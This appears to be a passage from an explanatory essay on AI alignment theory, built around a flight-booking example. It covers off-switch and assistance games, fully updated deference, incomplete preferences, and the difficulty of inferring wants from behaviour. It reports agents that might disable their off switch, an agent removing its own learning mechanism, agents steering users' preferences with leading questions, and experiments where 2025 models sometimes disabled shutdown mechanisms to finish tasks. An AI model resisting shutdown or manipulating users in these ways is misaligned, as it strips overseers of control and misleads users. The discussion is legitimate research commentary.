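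This works only if the agent can learn something about U from her decision. If she tossed a coin, letting her decide would be worth −1, less than doing nothing. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, letting her decide is worth 6 − 14e, which is still the best option if e is below about 43%. Some users are less reliable than that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

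### When the agent stops deferring

An agent gains less from consulting its user as it learns more about her. The table shows the same calculation for an agent that has become more confident that the flight is good.

| Probability that the flight is good | Book at once | She decides and never errs | She decides and errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 8.5 |
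| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

If the user makes one mistake in twenty, the agent stops consulting her once it is about 97% sure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when an agent has no doubt left, waiting for her decision is optimal only if she is perfectly rational. Even then, waiting is only as good as acting at once, so if asking has any downside, acting at once is better.

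Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, and which is unsure only what that colour is. The machine has a reason to ask people about colours, but once they have answered, it has no reason to let them switch it off.

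One reply is that an agent with accurate beliefs doesn't need much correction. If it is 99% sure that each flight it books is a good one, and that confidence is justified, it books a bad flight only about once in a hundred times. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that even an agent that knows the user's utility function exactly may not know something she does, such as that there is a strike at the airport, so her veto can still be useful.

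Designers could also keep the agent less certain than the evidence warrants, but that makes it less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the agent had more actions to choose from.

The first reply fails if the agent never considered the truth as a possibility. The agent in the socket example was certain and wrong, and the paperclip machine is certain of its objective. Uncertainty about preferences therefore gives people time to correct an agent, but it can't make up for a learning method that leads to the wrong answer. The model also assumes that the agent can learn about its objective only from the user's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources of information might disable the switch,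 learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

### Does deference need incomplete preferences?

These games give the user a single utility function, so she can rank every pair of outcomes. Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that this assumption can prevent deference. In their version, the user first sends the agent a set of comparisons, from which it learns her utilities. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, an agent that kept only its best estimate of her utility function never deferred to her.

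If a traveller can't weigh sleep against working time, but the agent doesn't accept "neither" as an answer, she might choose the day flight on Monday and the night flight on Thursday. Benavoli and colleagues prove that under a simple model of such forced choices, she looks like someone with one utility function who makes mistakes, especially when the two considerations conflict. An agent with no uncertainty then never defers to her, although she did nothing irrational. Developers usually train language models on forced choices between two responses, a procedure Benavoli and colleagues call "flawed from the start". They also prove that if the user can say that two options are incomparable, a rational user's agent never finds deferring worse than another option on every utility.

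The argument is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The forced choices rule out deference only for an agent that is certain. An uncertain agent may still defer to a user who seems to make mistakes, as in the last column of the table above. Even when deferring is undominated, the agent might not defer, because acting at once may be undominated too.

The second result also seems to depend on how the agent compares uncertain payoffs. Suppose the traveller has the earlier evening flight, which scores 0.45 for both sleep and working time. The agent could swap it for a flight that is equally likely to score 1 for sleep and 0 for working time, or the reverse. The traveller knows which of these it is, but can't rank either against the evening flight, so if the agent asks, she keeps the flight she has. An agent that compares expected scores swaps without asking, because swapping gives 0.5 for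 both sleep and working time, while asking gives 0.45. This again conflicts with Negative Dominance, and an agent could avoid the conflict by using only her order, as the robot bee does.

The "non-Archimedean" utilities in the title concern shutdown. If obeying a shutdown instruction only adds a fixed bonus to an agent's utility, enough unfinished tasks can outweigh it. Benavoli and colleagues therefore put the instruction at the top of a priority list, so that no number of tasks can outweigh it. They acknowledge that this suits clear instructions better than broad principles. For example, a self-driving car whose first priority was never to kill anyone might never drive, since every journey carries some risk.

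### Wants or mistakes?

An agent that learns from a user's behaviour has to separate what she wants from the errors she makes in pursuing it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that an agent can't do this from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes her biases. Many different pairs produce the same behaviour.

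Suppose a traveller always books a flight at 5 a.m. because it costs €40 less than the one at 9 a.m.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What the agent should book |
|---|---|---|
| €40 more than the extra sleep | Correctly | 5 a.m. |
| The extra sleep more than €40 | Underestimates how tired she will be | 9 a.m. |
| The extra sleep more than €40 | Always picks what she likes less | 9 a.m. |
| Neither more than the other | Out of habit | Either |

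All four explanations predict the same bookings, so more bookings of this kind can't distinguish them. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some of the absurd explanations are about as simple as the true one, which has to describe her biases as well as her preferences. The agent needs an assumption about how people err, and it can't get that from behaviour alone. "Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…", an essay in the online series *Value Learning*, discusses this problem.

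Unlisted attributes can also bias what a system learns about a user. If direct flights are more likely to have power sockets, the bookings of someone who needs a socket will make her look keener on direct flights than she is. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, warn that such biases don't shrink with more data. They would rather align AI systems with explicit principles, because they think people are better at defining rational principles than at acting on them. But whoever chooses the principles may also leave something out.

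### How far direct questions help

When an agent asks a user, "Would you pay €40 more to leave at 9 a.m.?", her answer is also behaviour, from which the agent must infer what she wants. In the Bradley-Terry model, a user who tends to choose what she prefers gives the same answers, with the same probabilities, as a user with the opposite preferences who tends to choose what she likes less, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them. In practice, the agent can rule out the second explanation by assuming that people usually choose what they prefer.

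That assumption doesn't settle the case of the early flight. The traveller may say when she books that she wouldn't pay €40 for more sleep, then say on the morning of the flight that she would. Both answers can be sincere, so the agent needs a rule for which one to act on. It could ask her for the rule, but her answer might also depend on when it asks.

Questions still let the agent do things it can't do by watching. It can ask about choices she has never faced, remind her how tired she was last time, and ask whether she now considers the earlier bookings mistakes. A yes is evidence about her biases as well as her preferences. This evidence is useful only if the agent has some reason to trust her judgement of herself, but assuming that is much weaker than assuming all her bookings were right.

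### Can a question change the preference?

If a user forms her preference while answering a question, the agent can influence that preference through its wording, and may gain by doing so. Suppose an agent is scored on how often it satisfies her preferences, and it can find a suitable flight for 60% of her trips if she prefers to fly by day, but for 95% if she prefers to fly at night. It could raise its score by asking, "Wouldn't you rather avoid the daytime crowds?"

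An agent that is still learning its values may have an interest in which ones it ends up with, a problem Armstrong calls motivated value selection. An agent can also have a reason to stop learning. Soares points out that if it currently gives a high rating to a world full of smiling mechanical figures, and predicts that more training data would lower that rating, it may try to remove its own learning mechanism. An agent in an assistance game avoids this second problem because it tries to maximise the user's actual reward and treats its current ratings only as estimates.

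The first problem remains because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that θ never changes, so their robot would interpret every new answer as evidence about a preference the user had all along. *New year, new research agenda post* describes how this kind of assumption can lead to manipulation. If designers model people as impossible to manipulate, an agent that maximises the preferences inferred from that model will manipulate them heavily, because it will take their high ratings of deception as evidence that they enjoy it.

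Forbidding an agent from influencing a user's preferences at all would be too strict. If an airline introduces flat beds, telling the traveller may change her mind about night flights, and she would probably want to know. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) distinguishes changes that people would endorse on reflection from changes caused by pressure or manipulation. A preference order can't capture this distinction because it doesn't record why someone's ranking changed.

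### Are preferences the right target?

Edelman and colleagues consider this a general weakness of preferences. Someone who puts her career before her relationships has the same preference order whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. If an app treats compulsive scrolling as a preference, it will supply more to scroll. Some economists and philosophers propose using "laundered" preferences, which are corrected for bias or missing information. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone must still decide what counts as a bias or as enough information, and that preferences provide no way to decide this.

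They also object that a preference order leaves out the user's reasons. An agent that knows only that the traveller prefers day flights to night flights can't tell whether flat beds would change her mind. If it also knows that she is protecting her sleep, it can make a good guess. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues propose that an AI system should instead follow standards that suit its role, such as the role of an assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards.

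Defenders can reply that an order can rank outcomes by honesty or friendship as well as by seats and fares, and that the first traveller's scores for sleep and working time already include her reasons. An agent that uses those scores would expect her to like a flat bed. Benavoli and colleagues answer several objections by allowing for incomparable options, priorities and mistakes. They keep preferences as the target, though they don't fully endorse the moral theory behind it. Preference methods also offer proven limits on the number of questions and on regret. Edelman and colleagues recommend "thick models of value", which would represent reasons and social context, but they acknowledge that these models are still mostly theoretical.

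But a designer has to know that sleep matters before listing it as a score. Edelman and colleagues argue that elicitation has the same problem, because an agent could ask for infinitely many comparisons and already needs some idea of what people value to choose among them.

The choice of target matters more for some systems than others. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. A traveller might tell her agent to book the cheapest flight (an instruction) but mean the cheapest reasonable one (an intention). The flights she has booked before all leave at 5 a.m. (a revealed preference), though she would choose 9 a.m. if she remembered how tired she gets (an ideal preference). Flying less might be best for her health (an interest), and she may think that flying is wrong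 because of its effect on the climate (a value). A booking agent can resolve most such conflicts with a question or two. The critics' case is stronger for a system that decides what a person reads all day, because it can change their preferences without their noticing.

### Knowing a preference and acting on it

A system can know exactly what a user wants and still do something else. Soares compares this to how people know that sex evolved for reproduction but don't conclude that contraceptives are wrong. Assistance games avoid the problem by defining the robot's reward as the human's reward. Developers of real systems have to train them to pursue what the user wants.

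Benavoli and colleagues discuss experiments by Schlatter and others in which models from 2025, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt is supposed to take precedence.

If the model misjudged whether the task or the shutdown mattered more to the user, asking would have helped, but not if it knew the shutdown mattered more and carried on anyway. A booking agent with that tendency could describe the traveller's preferences perfectly and still book a flight that doesn't match them.
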